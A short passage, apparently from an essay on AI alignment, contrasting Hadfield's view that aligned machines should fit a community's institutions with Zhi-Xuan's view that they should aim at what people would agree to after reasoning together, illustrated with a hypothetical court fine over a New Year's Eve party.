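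They also differ about what a machine should aim at. For Hadfield, an aligned machine fits a community's institutions, and whether machines should help change the norms is a separate question for people to settle through those institutions. Zhi-Xuan wants machines to aim at what people would agree to after reasoning together, partly because many existing norms are bad. Suppose a court fines the host of the New Year's Eve party although every neighbour had agreed to the noise. A machine that had predicted the fine would have been right about what the court would do, but one that had recommended an exception could still have been right about what the neighbours wanted. More observations of the court would not show which machine had done its job.
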